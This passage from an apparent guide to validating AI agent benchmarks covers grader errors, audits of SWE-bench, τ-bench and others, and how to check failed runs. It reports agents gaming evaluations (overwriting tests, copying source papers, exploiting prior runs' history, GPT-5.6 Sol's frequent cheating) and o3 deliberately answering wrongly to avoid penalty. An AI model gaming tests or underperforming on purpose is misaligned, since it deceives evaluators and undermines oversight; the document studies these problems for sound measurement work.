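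Requiring agreement also tends to exclude work in which competent people reach different conclusions, such as a lawyer's decision whether to settle a case or a manager's choice between two projects. Such decisions rarely have one correct answer, so excluding them is reasonable for a test that needs one, but an agent's score on the remaining tasks is poor evidence of how it would handle them.

Agreement does not guarantee that a task is sound, either. Reviewers approved all 500 tasks in 2024, but the later audit found serious faults in at least 82 of them. It is hard to imagine every correct solution that a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI had many more attempts by capable models to examine, which made it much easier to notice working solutions that failed the tests.

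## Whether passes and failures are scored correctly

A grader understates agents' ability when it rejects working solutions and overstates it when it accepts broken ones. The same grader can make both errors, which then partly cancel out in the average, so a believable score is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

### Two links between ability and a pass

Zhu and colleagues describe two conditions for a benchmark score to reflect an agent's ability. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

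τ-bench shows how easily a shortcut can arise. In 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database as it was, and it passes all 19. This do-nothing agent therefore scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o that scored 35%. In retail, only 6% of the tasks have this weakness.

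Whether this case violates task validity or outcome validity depends on how the evaluator defines the task. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the silent agent completed it without any ability, so task validity fails. If the task is to refuse and tell the customer why, the agent didn't complete it but the grader passed it anyway, so outcome validity fails. Zhu and colleagues classify the case both ways at different points.

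The total score doesn't show which kinds of task an agent can do. Suppose two agents each pass 25 of the 50 airline tasks. One passes all 19 tasks that call for a refusal and six of the 31 others, while the second passes ten refusal tasks and 15 others. Both score 50%, but the second agent is much better at changing bookings. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show the difference.

### How the checklist works

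Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults. They based it on 17 prominent benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, and their own experience building tests. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

Of the ten checks on task validity, several concern matters such as leftover files and request limits, and others concern the answers. The developer should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, verify that they are correct, and ideally supply a program that solves each task automatically. The developer should also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

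The checks on outcome validity depend on the type of grader.

| Grader | How it can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole answer with a key | Rejects "two days" when the key has "48 hours" | Whether it accepts equivalent wording |
| Searches the answer for a phrase | Accepts "not refundable" when the key has "refundable", or a list of every possible answer | Whether it handles negation, lists and lucky guesses |
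| Asks a language model to judge | Accepts a confident but wrong answer | Whether the judge agrees with people and with itself |
| Runs tests written by people | Misses an unusual case | Whether people have vetted the tests, and how much of the code the tests run |
| Runs a program on generated inputs | Uses inputs that can't reveal the error | Whether the inputs vary in ways that affect the output |
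| Compares the final state with a key | Rejects a valid alternative, or overlooks damage elsewhere | Whether the key covers every valid result and the comparison covers unrelated data |

The row on generated inputs is the least obvious. Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A grader that tests only negative numbers, even a million of them, will accept a program that always returns zero.

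*AgentSuite* builds on a similar idea, that many errors arise from inconsistencies between connected parts of a task, such as a scoring rule that requires something the request doesn't mention. Its auditing software therefore uses fixed rules and a language model to check the request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules against one another.

### What the checklist found

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

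The sizes of the faults are hard to compare because some figures describe what an agent could gain and others describe what agents did gain. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without solving anything, because it could overwrite the tests. This doesn't show that any published score came from overwriting them. The 38% on τ-bench is likewise the score of one trivial agent, so subtracting 38 points from every other agent's score would be wrong.

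KernelBench has agents write code for graphics processors. Its grader varied the numbers in the test inputs but not their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs written by an AI system and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

OSWorld's fault lowered scores. Some of its desktop tasks use live websites in the Chrome browser, and the graders locate elements of a page with selectors, which are addresses in the page's code. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that this made the best open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks 28 percentage points too low. The broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so this is the largest error the fault could cause, and it would mean the agent could have passed all 13.

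They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for a particular command, which could appear there without having run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. They found a second fault because agents succeeded at another attack suspiciously often in trial runs, whereas developers more often investigate a test because its scores look too low. The agents could directly reach a server that only the attacked application was supposed to contact, and closing that route cut success rates by 10%.

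### Broken patches that pass the tests

OpenAI's audits showed that SWE-bench's tests reject some working fixes, but the tests also accept broken ones. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote more tests to look for these broken fixes.

Their software has GPT-4o write new tests from the bug report, the original tests and an outline of the project's code. It then runs these tests on two versions of the program, one with the original programmers' fix and one with the agent's. If the results differ, at least one fix behaves wrongly on a case the old tests missed, or the new test is bad. Two of the researchers examined the differences by hand and decided whether the old tests were inadequate.

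One task concerns a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values and should handle missing data. An agent's patch passed the original test, which removes values from both *x* and *y*, but stopped with an error when the new test removed a value from *x* alone.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. If a test's log ran over two lines, the program could read a comment as the test's name and miss that test. Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks, also had both problems.

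| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 26 of 500 | 23 of 300 |
| Patches wrongly recorded as passes | 169 | 176 |
| Leaderboard entries whose rank changed | 11 of 45 (24.4%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) |

These counts are minimums. The method works only on tasks where at least one patch passes the old tests, and no agent had produced such a patch for about 18% of the tasks in Verified. New tests can also miss errors, as the old ones did.

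Under the stronger grading, the average entry on the Verified leaderboard lost fewer than four passes out of 500 tasks, or about 0.75 percentage points. Ranks still changed because the agents' scores were so close. Amazon's agent had led one called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but it lost seven passes and devlo lost three, leaving both at 53.6%.

More recent results suggest that the ranking of the top agents was never well supported. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that the scores of adjacent agents in Verified's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reorders adjacent agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would. Changes in rank are therefore a poor measure of how bad the tests are, since any disturbance will reorder agents that are nearly tied.

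### Finished work recorded as failure

Graders for web and desktop tasks also often wrongly reject work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether the agent had really failed in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader rejected finished work | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
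| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a human-verification check from another. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The OSWorld runs came from a revised version of the benchmark, so one round of repairs had not removed every fault.

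The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks by error rate. WorkArena had zero scoring errors out of 24, for example, but its true error rate could still be above 10%. WorkArena plausibly does have fewer errors, because it checks records in a database, whereas WebArena often compares text and AssistantBench depends on the open web.

It was often hard to tell whether an agent had failed. Two language models judged all 150 runs, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, each judge considered some of the grader's verdicts wrong, from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found eight cases of wrongly rejected work instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. An evaluator who keeps only a text log may therefore miss many of the grader's errors.

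Overly exact answer keys can distort scores even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the key contained more decimal places, and that some tasks were ambiguous or gave slightly different results each time. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, these two scores don't show how much of the gain came from fixing the grader.

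### What grading errors do to a score

A short formula shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *b* the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of wrong work that it accepts. Recorded passes consist of the correct work that the grader doesn't reject and the wrong work that it accepts, so the observed score is

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose the grader rejects 15% of correct work and accepts 10% of wrong work. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 81%. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% scores 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 25%.

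The pattern is easier to see in another form of the same equation:

$$s = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With these error rates, the score can't fall below 10% or rise above 85%, and every true difference between agents shrinks by a quarter. The two agents' true rates differ by 75 points, but their scores differ by only 56. Scores are too low for agents whose true rate is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 40%, and too high for agents below it. An agent at exactly 40% gets the right score even though 12% of its verdicts are wrong.

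More runs don't help with this. They make the estimate of 81% more precise, but they bring it no closer to 95%. If the evaluator has measured both error rates by checking a sample of passes and failures by hand, she can solve the equation for *p*:

$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures and found that 10.7% were finished work. She can't use that figure as *b*, which is a share of the correct work. If the same 10.7% applied to an agent that scores 40%, the wrongly rejected work would make up 6.4% of all its runs. Assuming its passes were all genuine, its true rate would be 46.4%, and *b* would be 6.4/46.4, or 14%. For an agent that scores 80%, the same audit result would mean a *b* of under 3%. She also can't estimate *a* from the audit, since it didn't examine any passes.

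### How grading errors reverse a ranking

If the grader's error rates are the same for every agent, the order of the scores is still right on average, as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. The order can change when the error rates differ between agents, as in this invented example.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
| Correct work rejected | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong work accepted | 5% | 15% |
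| Observed score | 53% | 59% |

Agent A is 5 points better than Agent B but appears 6 points worse. Perhaps A solves problems in ways the answer key doesn't cover, while B's code tends to meet the visible requirements but break on unusual cases.

The two SWE-bench leaders are a real but mild example of uneven grading errors. After the correction, Amazon and devlo each had 268 correct patches and 232 wrong ones. The old grading had accepted seven of Amazon's wrong patches (3.0%) but only three of devlo's (1.3%), and that alone produced Amazon's lead. With counts this small, the difference in rates may be chance.

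METR's time-horizon tasks include a clearer example of a grader favoring one kind of behavior. According to the same Anthropic guide, some of these tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to beat that score. An agent that stopped at the stated score failed, while one that ignored the instruction and kept improving could pass. This error lowers the scores of agents that follow instructions more than the scores of agents that don't.

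### Correct results that mislead

A pass can mislead even when the grader is right that the work is done, because the agent may have found the answer instead of working it out. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether the claimed result occurred from the question of whether it came from information about the target that the agent picked up along the way.

BenchJack (2026) analyses a benchmark's evaluation code and constructs ways of exploiting it. This can prove that a high score is possible without the intended ability, but not that any agent obtained its score that way. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what agents did in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, looking for three steps.

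1. The evaluation exposes something that affects the score and that the agent was not supposed to have, such as a published solution or a hidden test.
2. The agent uses it to obtain or improve its score.
3. The grader gives credit for the result, so the score overstates the ability that the benchmark claims to measure.

A score isn't misleading just because the agent opened a hidden file it didn't use, or copied an answer that earned no credit. But a score can be misleading even if the agent exploited nothing, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission. It can also be misleading when the agent breaks no rule. Searching the web is ordinary behavior, but it defeats a test of independent reasoning if the search turns up the solution.

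On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 960 attempts and passed 494. Shao and colleagues judged 331 of those passes (67.0%) misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. If all 331 counted as failures, the pass rate would drop from 51% to 17%. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, since the agents might have solved some of the problems without the paper.

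Shao and colleagues found that 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab (67%) were misleading. The next highest rate was 21.7%, on SWE-bench Verified, and several benchmarks had no misleading runs. But for three versions of SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench, they examined only runs that already looked suspicious. The SWE-bench Verified figure is a share of 106 such runs, so it can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

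A language model, GPT-5.5, made the judgments from selected parts of each log, and a program checked that the evidence it cited existed. To test the model's accuracy, people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science passes by hand. They found 38 copied solutions, 12 genuine ones, and three answers recalled from memory, which the test didn't cover. The model flagged 29 of the copied solutions and two of the genuine ones. So 94% of the solutions it flagged were copied, but it missed about a quarter of the copied solutions.

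The judge is also a grader, so the formula for grading errors applies to it. With *b* = 9/38 and *a* = 2/12, a reported rate of 67% corresponds to a true rate of about 84%. Twelve genuine solutions are far too few for a reliable correction, but this suggests that the reported rate is more likely too low than too high. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs in more than half of the cases, though it flagged them nearly as often as Kimi's (65.0% against 69.7%).

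### Measuring the inflation

To find out how much a shortcut raised a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it, on the same task:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

They call this the Mislead gap. Measuring it requires a fair comparison, such as a second run with the shortcut closed, and they had one in only five cases. Scores run from 0 to 1.

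| Fault | Basis of the comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission | New score after checking that the output was valid | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench had a loophole in its scoring | Scores published by its developers | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench's feedback helped the agent towards the target | Scores published by its developers | 0.835 |
| The order of the variables revealed which ones caused the others | The same test without the revealing order | 0.621 |
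| The source papers for Frontier Science problems were available | Runs that did not rely on the paper | 0.447 |

These cases show that a single shortcut can account for most of a score. They don't show how much shortcuts inflate scores on average, because a case was included only if somebody had made a comparison, and people are most likely to make and publish one when the effect is large. The researchers constructed the case with the variables as a demonstration.

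The Frontier Science figure is also less reliable than one from a rerun would be. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a difference exactly equal to the reported gap. If the gap compares those two groups, part of it may have another cause, such as the agent finding papers more often for the easier problems.

### Bounds when the evidence runs out

An auditor can correct a verdict only if the run left enough evidence. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (2026), Gao and Zhou listed the evidence required by each benchmark's own definition of success and compared it with the files the runs had saved. A run is an evidence pass if the files support the claimed success, an evidence fail if they contradict it, and unknown if they are not enough to tell.

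Counting all the unknown runs as failures gives the lowest score consistent with the evidence, and counting them all as passes gives the highest. The same is true of runs whose operations are still pending.

| Benchmark | Recorded score | Bounds | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
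| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phone apps, has the least informative result. Half of its runs did not save the phone's final state, so readers can't tell whether the agent is poor or fairly good. The recorded score of 61.0% may be right, but nobody can confirm it from the files. The retail benchmark's files do show whether nearly every run passed or failed, and its recorded score is 6 points above the highest score they support. In some of those runs, the grader accepted the work even though a required action had failed.

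AppWorld's score did not change when it was checked against AppWorld's own definition of success, but that is a narrow test, and narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. Gao and Zhou note that stricter checks still reveal things its grader does not detect.

The main advantage of the bounds over dropping the unknown runs is that they don't require any assumption about why evidence is missing. *AgentEval* (2026) explains that they do require the labels the auditor assigned to be correct, and every unknown run to have had a definite outcome that is missing from the files. The second condition fails when an agent asks a question and nobody replies, because the outcome depends on what the answer would have been. The width of the bounds then shows only how much is unresolved, and neither end is a success rate that those runs could have had.

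### Runs in which the agent broke the rules

METR faced a similar gap in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, so METR probably did not exaggerate the problem. R&D World reports METR's estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon under three treatments of the cheating runs.

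| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and runs were the same. The middle estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Such a large range doesn't require a huge change in the number of passes. Suppose an agent honestly passes 50 of 100 runs, honestly fails 20 and cheats in 30. Its pass rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon magnifies such differences because it depends mainly on a few long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that discarding the cheating runs meant losing data from some of METR's most informative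 tasks.

How cheating should be scored depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. METR normally counts it as failure, which suits a claim about how often the agent delivers work that a user could accept. But a score of zero doesn't show that the agent was unable to do the task honestly, since it may have taken a shortcut on a task well within its ability. In a safety assessment, this rule can make a capable agent look harmless. Counting cheating as success can instead overstate the agent's abilities.

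Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done about as well in them as in the others. That is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. All three estimates also depend on detecting the cheating, because an undetected attempt that succeeds counts as an ordinary pass.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's normal rule. Both of the other estimates would put it far ahead. METR did not pick one of the three and considers none of them a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Narrowing the range would require rerunning the same tasks with the shortcuts closed, so that the agent must do the work or fail.

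## How to check the evaluation before blaming the system

A recorded failure looks the same whether the agent, the task, the grader, the environment or the test harness caused it. To find the cause, an evaluator should start with easy checks that could make later ones unnecessary. Studying an agent's reasoning is pointless if its connection dropped halfway through, and so is rerunning a task if the grader can't pass any correct answer.

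### Six checks on a failed run

| Check | What to do about a fault | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the run was healthy | Repeat the run | Crashes, lost connections and provider errors |
| 2. Pass a reference solution through the grader | Repair the task or the grader | An impossible task, or a grader that rejects everything |
| 3. Compare the instructions, the policy and the grader | Repair or drop the task | Hidden requirements and contradictory rules |
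| 4. Check the starting state and any pending work | Restore the state and rerun, or wait and rescore | Damage from an earlier run, or a score taken too early |
| 5. Read the record of actions | Note the suspected cause and test it | Visible causes, such as a refusal or a broken tool |
| 6. Change one suspected cause and rerun | Repair it for every agent and run them all again | That cause as the whole explanation |

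Only after these checks does it make sense to say that the agent lacks an ability.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of electrical engineering task and uses a program to recompute the physics of each answer. For the first check, its test harness sorts failed runs by cause and repeats only those that failed because of infrastructure, such as a provider error, a dropped connection or an exhausted usage quota. If the environment was working and the agent gave a bad answer, a malformed one or none, the run counts as a failure.

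Rerunning ordinary failures would give the agent extra chances to pass. An agent that passes half of its runs would score 87.5% if the evaluator allowed up to two retries of each failed run. Trashchenkov therefore records how many attempts each result took and why the earlier ones failed, and reports scores both with and without retries.

Some failures are hard to classify. An agent that installs a large software library and runs out of memory has hit a limit of the machine, but through its own choice. The evaluator should decide how to treat such cases before the runs begin, or she may be tempted to excuse them in one agent and not in another.

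In the second check, a reference solution that passes shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The grader may still reject other correct answers, as it did in SWE-bench's Pylint task. (A do-nothing agent tests for the opposite error, a grader that accepts too much.)

The reference solution can also contain the same mistake as the grader. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, the agent has to find the broken section of a power network from customers' complaints and from indicators, which register a fault current only if the fault lies further down the line. All three agents named the same section, which fitted both the complaints and the indicators, but the grader had a different section as the correct answer. An off-by-one error made it require a signal from an indicator at the far end of the broken section. The program that produced the reference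 solution used the same function, so its answer matched the grader's. One defence is to compare the grader with answers worked out by hand, which Trashchenkov has so far done for three kinds of task.

For the third check, the evaluator can list everything the grader tests and look for the sentence in the instructions or policy that requires each item. Anthropic recommends that two experts in the field independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Its example of a failure is a Terminal-Bench task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. In the airline example, this check would expose the answer key that lists a refusal even though the policy allows changes to economy tickets.

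Fourth, the evaluator confirms that the reset before the run worked and that, as Casheekar and Tangirala advise, no operation still in progress at the end could change the result. She should also do this for runs that passed, because in some internal tests Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the history of code changes from earlier runs.

### Reading the log

The fifth check is log analysis, the systematic study of what went into a run, what the agent did and what came out. Reconstructing the inputs can take some work, because the agent's instructions come from several sources. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also logging the grader's input, rules and decision, since the grader may have caused the error.

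Runs that score zero can look very different in the log. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because the models abruptly refused in some runs and stopped engaging in others. They also cite a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly. Neither kind of failure shows that the model lacked the ability. A log won't expose every such case, since a model can hold back without writing that it is doing so.

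In the airline example, the log would show whether the agent looked up the fare class, what the database returned, and whether the agent asked for a payment card. If the agent asked and nobody replied, the evaluation may have caused the failure. If the agent read that the ticket was basic economy and changed the flights anyway, that is strong evidence of a real error by the agent.

The sixth check is to change one thing and run the task again, because a plausible explanation from the log is still only a suspicion. Kirgis and colleagues describe how researchers at the nonprofit Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing Python packages. Since they changed nothing else, the packages are a convincing explanation for the improvement.

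One rerun is rarely enough, since the agent may pass or fail by luck. Suppose the agent passes none of five runs before the change and four of five after it. If the change made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. With one pass before and three after, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time, so the evaluator needs more runs.

The change must not make the task easier in some other way. Telling the airline agent which card to use supplies a missing fact. If the evaluator also lists the tools to call, a pass no longer shows that the missing fact caused the failure. If the agent still fails after the change, there may be a second fault, such as a wrong answer key.

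When nothing else explains the failures, the evaluator can conclude that the agent did not do this task reliably with this scaffold and these limits. To identify the missing ability, the evaluator needs more evidence, such as failures on other tasks that depend on the same rule and passes on similar tasks that don't. An assisted evaluation can help, because the smallest hint that turns failures into passes suggests what the agent lacked.

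### Tasks that no run passes

Checking every failed run this way would take too long, so evaluators need to know where to look first. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task after many attempts, such as 100, the cause is most often a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

An agent that fails all five of its runs could still have a true pass rate as high as 45%, but one that fails all 100 almost certainly passes less than about 3% of the time. Failing all 100 is strong evidence that something consistently prevents a pass, but it doesn't identify the cause.

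When an agent never passes a task, whether a broken task is the most likely cause depends on how hard the benchmark is. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible. If the agent also can't do ten of the sound tasks, 25 of the 35 it never passes (71%) are broken. On a harder benchmark where it can't do 200 of the sound tasks, only 25 of 225 (11%) are broken. Anthropic's advice is therefore better suited to benchmarks that leading models have largely mastered than to those designed to be too hard for them.

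Trashchenkov applies a similar rule across agents: when they all fail a task in the same way, the evaluator should suspect the task or the grader first. This rule uncovered the error in the power-line grader, as well as several unclear field descriptions, unstated conventions and overly strict comparisons. The agents recovered once these were corrected. However, all the agents failed in the same way on a task about scheduling energy storage, and inspection found nothing wrong with it. Trashchenkov accepts that the rule becomes less useful as tasks get harder and genuine failures more common, and that someone then has to work out the answers independently.

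### The audit of τ-bench's airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues used logs to audit all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They had results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in a simple scaffold from Sierra, which developed the benchmark.

The researchers began with two warning signs: tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often than weaker agents did. They used these to write and refine rules for recognising faulty tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rules, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

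Under the rules, a failure counts as the benchmark's fault only if the agent complied with the written policy, reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and failed because of an identifiable problem in the task. For example, the answer key might contradict the policy or the database, or it might accept only one of several reasonable readings of the request.

By this standard, 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty.

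| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key has the agent cancel a basic economy ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer's instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grader contains an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

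Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained. These two figures determine the average on the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues removed:

$$\frac{50 \times 20.8\% - 25 \times 40.0\%}{25} = 1.6\%$$

Removing half of the tasks can at most double the average, here to 41.6%. The result is close to that maximum because agents almost never passed the removed tasks five times in a row. Removing 25 sound tasks that were too hard for the agents would have had the same effect, so the evidence that the removed tasks were faulty comes from the individual judgments, not from the doubling.

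The agents' score on a repaired benchmark could also differ from 40.0%. Their overall pass^5 would be halfway between 40.0% and their pass^5 on the 25 repaired tasks, so it could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The conclusion that the original score was too low by nearly half assumes that the repaired tasks would be about as hard as the others.

An earlier audit of the same tasks by a team at Amazon independently supports the individual judgments. Kirgis and colleagues found it only after completing their own analysis. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 if they had flagged tasks at random. Removing only the 20 tasks on both lists would put mean pass^5 between 33% and 35%, so most of the increase doesn't depend on the tasks the audits disagree about.

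### Auditing only the failures

Under this audit's first rule, the judge checks whether the run failed and stops if it passed. The audit could therefore find only faults that lowered scores. τ-bench also has faults that raise them, since an agent that does nothing passes 19 of the airline tasks.

Auditing only an agent's failures can bias its score upward. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and its evaluator investigates the 40 failures and removes ten tasks that turn out to be faulty. The score rises to 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. If she had also examined the passes, she might have found eight that the agent obtained through a lenient grader or a leaked answer. Removing those tasks too would leave 52 passes out of 82, or 63.4%, eliminating about half of the 6.7-point increase.

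However careful the reviewers are, removing failures can only raise the score and removing passes can only lower it. With a score of 60%, the two effects cancel out only if passes make up 60% of the removed tasks, for instance 15 passes and ten failures. Several of the audits described earlier checked only one kind of result. Dong and colleagues checked computer-use runs recorded as failures, while Yu and colleagues looked for broken patches recorded as passes. Each audit is good evidence that one type of error exists, but neither can show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low overall.

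Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. Suppose agents A and B each pass 60 of 100 tasks, and A's developer audits only A's failures. She removes ten faulty tasks, six of which B had passed. A now scores 60 out of 90 and B scores 54 out of 90, so A leads by almost 7 points. The removals may all be justified, but any faulty tasks that A passed and B failed are still in the benchmark.

It is fairer to select runs at random from both the passes and the failures of every agent. The evaluator can sample failures more heavily if she expects more errors there, as long as she allows for this in the calculation. If she checks only 30 passes and finds no errors, the true share of wrong passes could still be nearly 10%.

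### Reviewing without favoring an agent

Reviewers are more likely to find an excuse for a run if they know that it failed or that it came from their employer's model. The evaluator should therefore remove the recorded result and the agent's name from the log. The batch should also include passes, because hiding the result achieves little if reviewers know that every run failed. Two people should judge each run separately before comparing notes. Kirgis and colleagues say in the main text of their paper that they withheld the recorded result from the model judges, but in the appendix they describe giving the judges failed runs and asking them to check the outcome first.

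Before the review, the evaluator should also decide what counts as a faulty task, what evidence is required to call a task faulty, and whether she will repair, rescore or drop it. Otherwise a reviewer can read the instructions generously when a favored agent fails and strictly when it passes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing these rules on cases that weren't used to write them, which is difficult with a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

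Model judges make reviewing many logs feasible, but they make errors. The table compares each automated or outside review with the researchers' final list of 25 faulty airline tasks. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are on the list, and recall is the share of tasks on the list that the reviewer flagged.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
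| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Both models found nearly all of the listed faults, but they also blamed the evaluation for many failures that the researchers attributed to the agent. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered sound. The recall figures may be too high because the researchers compiled their list of faults after seeing the models' results.

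Precision would probably be much lower on a benchmark with fewer faulty tasks. If GPT-5 had the same error rates on 100 tasks, ten of them faulty, it would flag about nine of the faulty tasks and 43 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct. A model's flags are therefore useful as a list for people to check, but poor grounds for removing tasks automatically.

Giving the judge more of the log doesn't always help. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested model auditors on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biological data analysis benchmark that has known faults. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 45.8% of those faults without a summary of what an agent had done, and 66.7% with one. Other models improved less or got slightly worse, and the share found by five models combined rose only from 83.3% to 87.5%. Even with the summary, Gemini produced 105 findings, which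 somebody would have to check.

Anthropic suggests calibrating judges against human experts, using a separate judge for each aspect of the work, and letting judges answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. The "Unknown" option matters a great deal in an audit, because a judge that must attribute a failure to either the agent or the benchmark will sometimes guess.

### When to stop looking for excuses

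A reviewer who looks long enough can find an excuse for almost any failure. Suppose she considers ten possible excuses, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to fit a failure that was really the agent's fault. If these chances are independent, she will wrongly excuse about 40% of such failures.

One way to prevent this is to set a limit before the review starts. The evaluator runs the same checks for every agent, tests each specific suspicion with a fixed number of reruns, and accepts the failure if the pass rate doesn't improve. Any new excuse should require new evidence, such as a line in the log or a conflict in the instructions, not just a belief that the model should have managed the task. If the evidence is missing, she should record the run as unresolved rather than assume that either the agent or the benchmark was sound.

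An evaluator can still reverse an accepted failure if someone later finds a fault in the task, as OpenAI did with tasks that its own reviewers had approved. The evaluator should then correct every agent's results on that task, including those from runs that benefited from the fault.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

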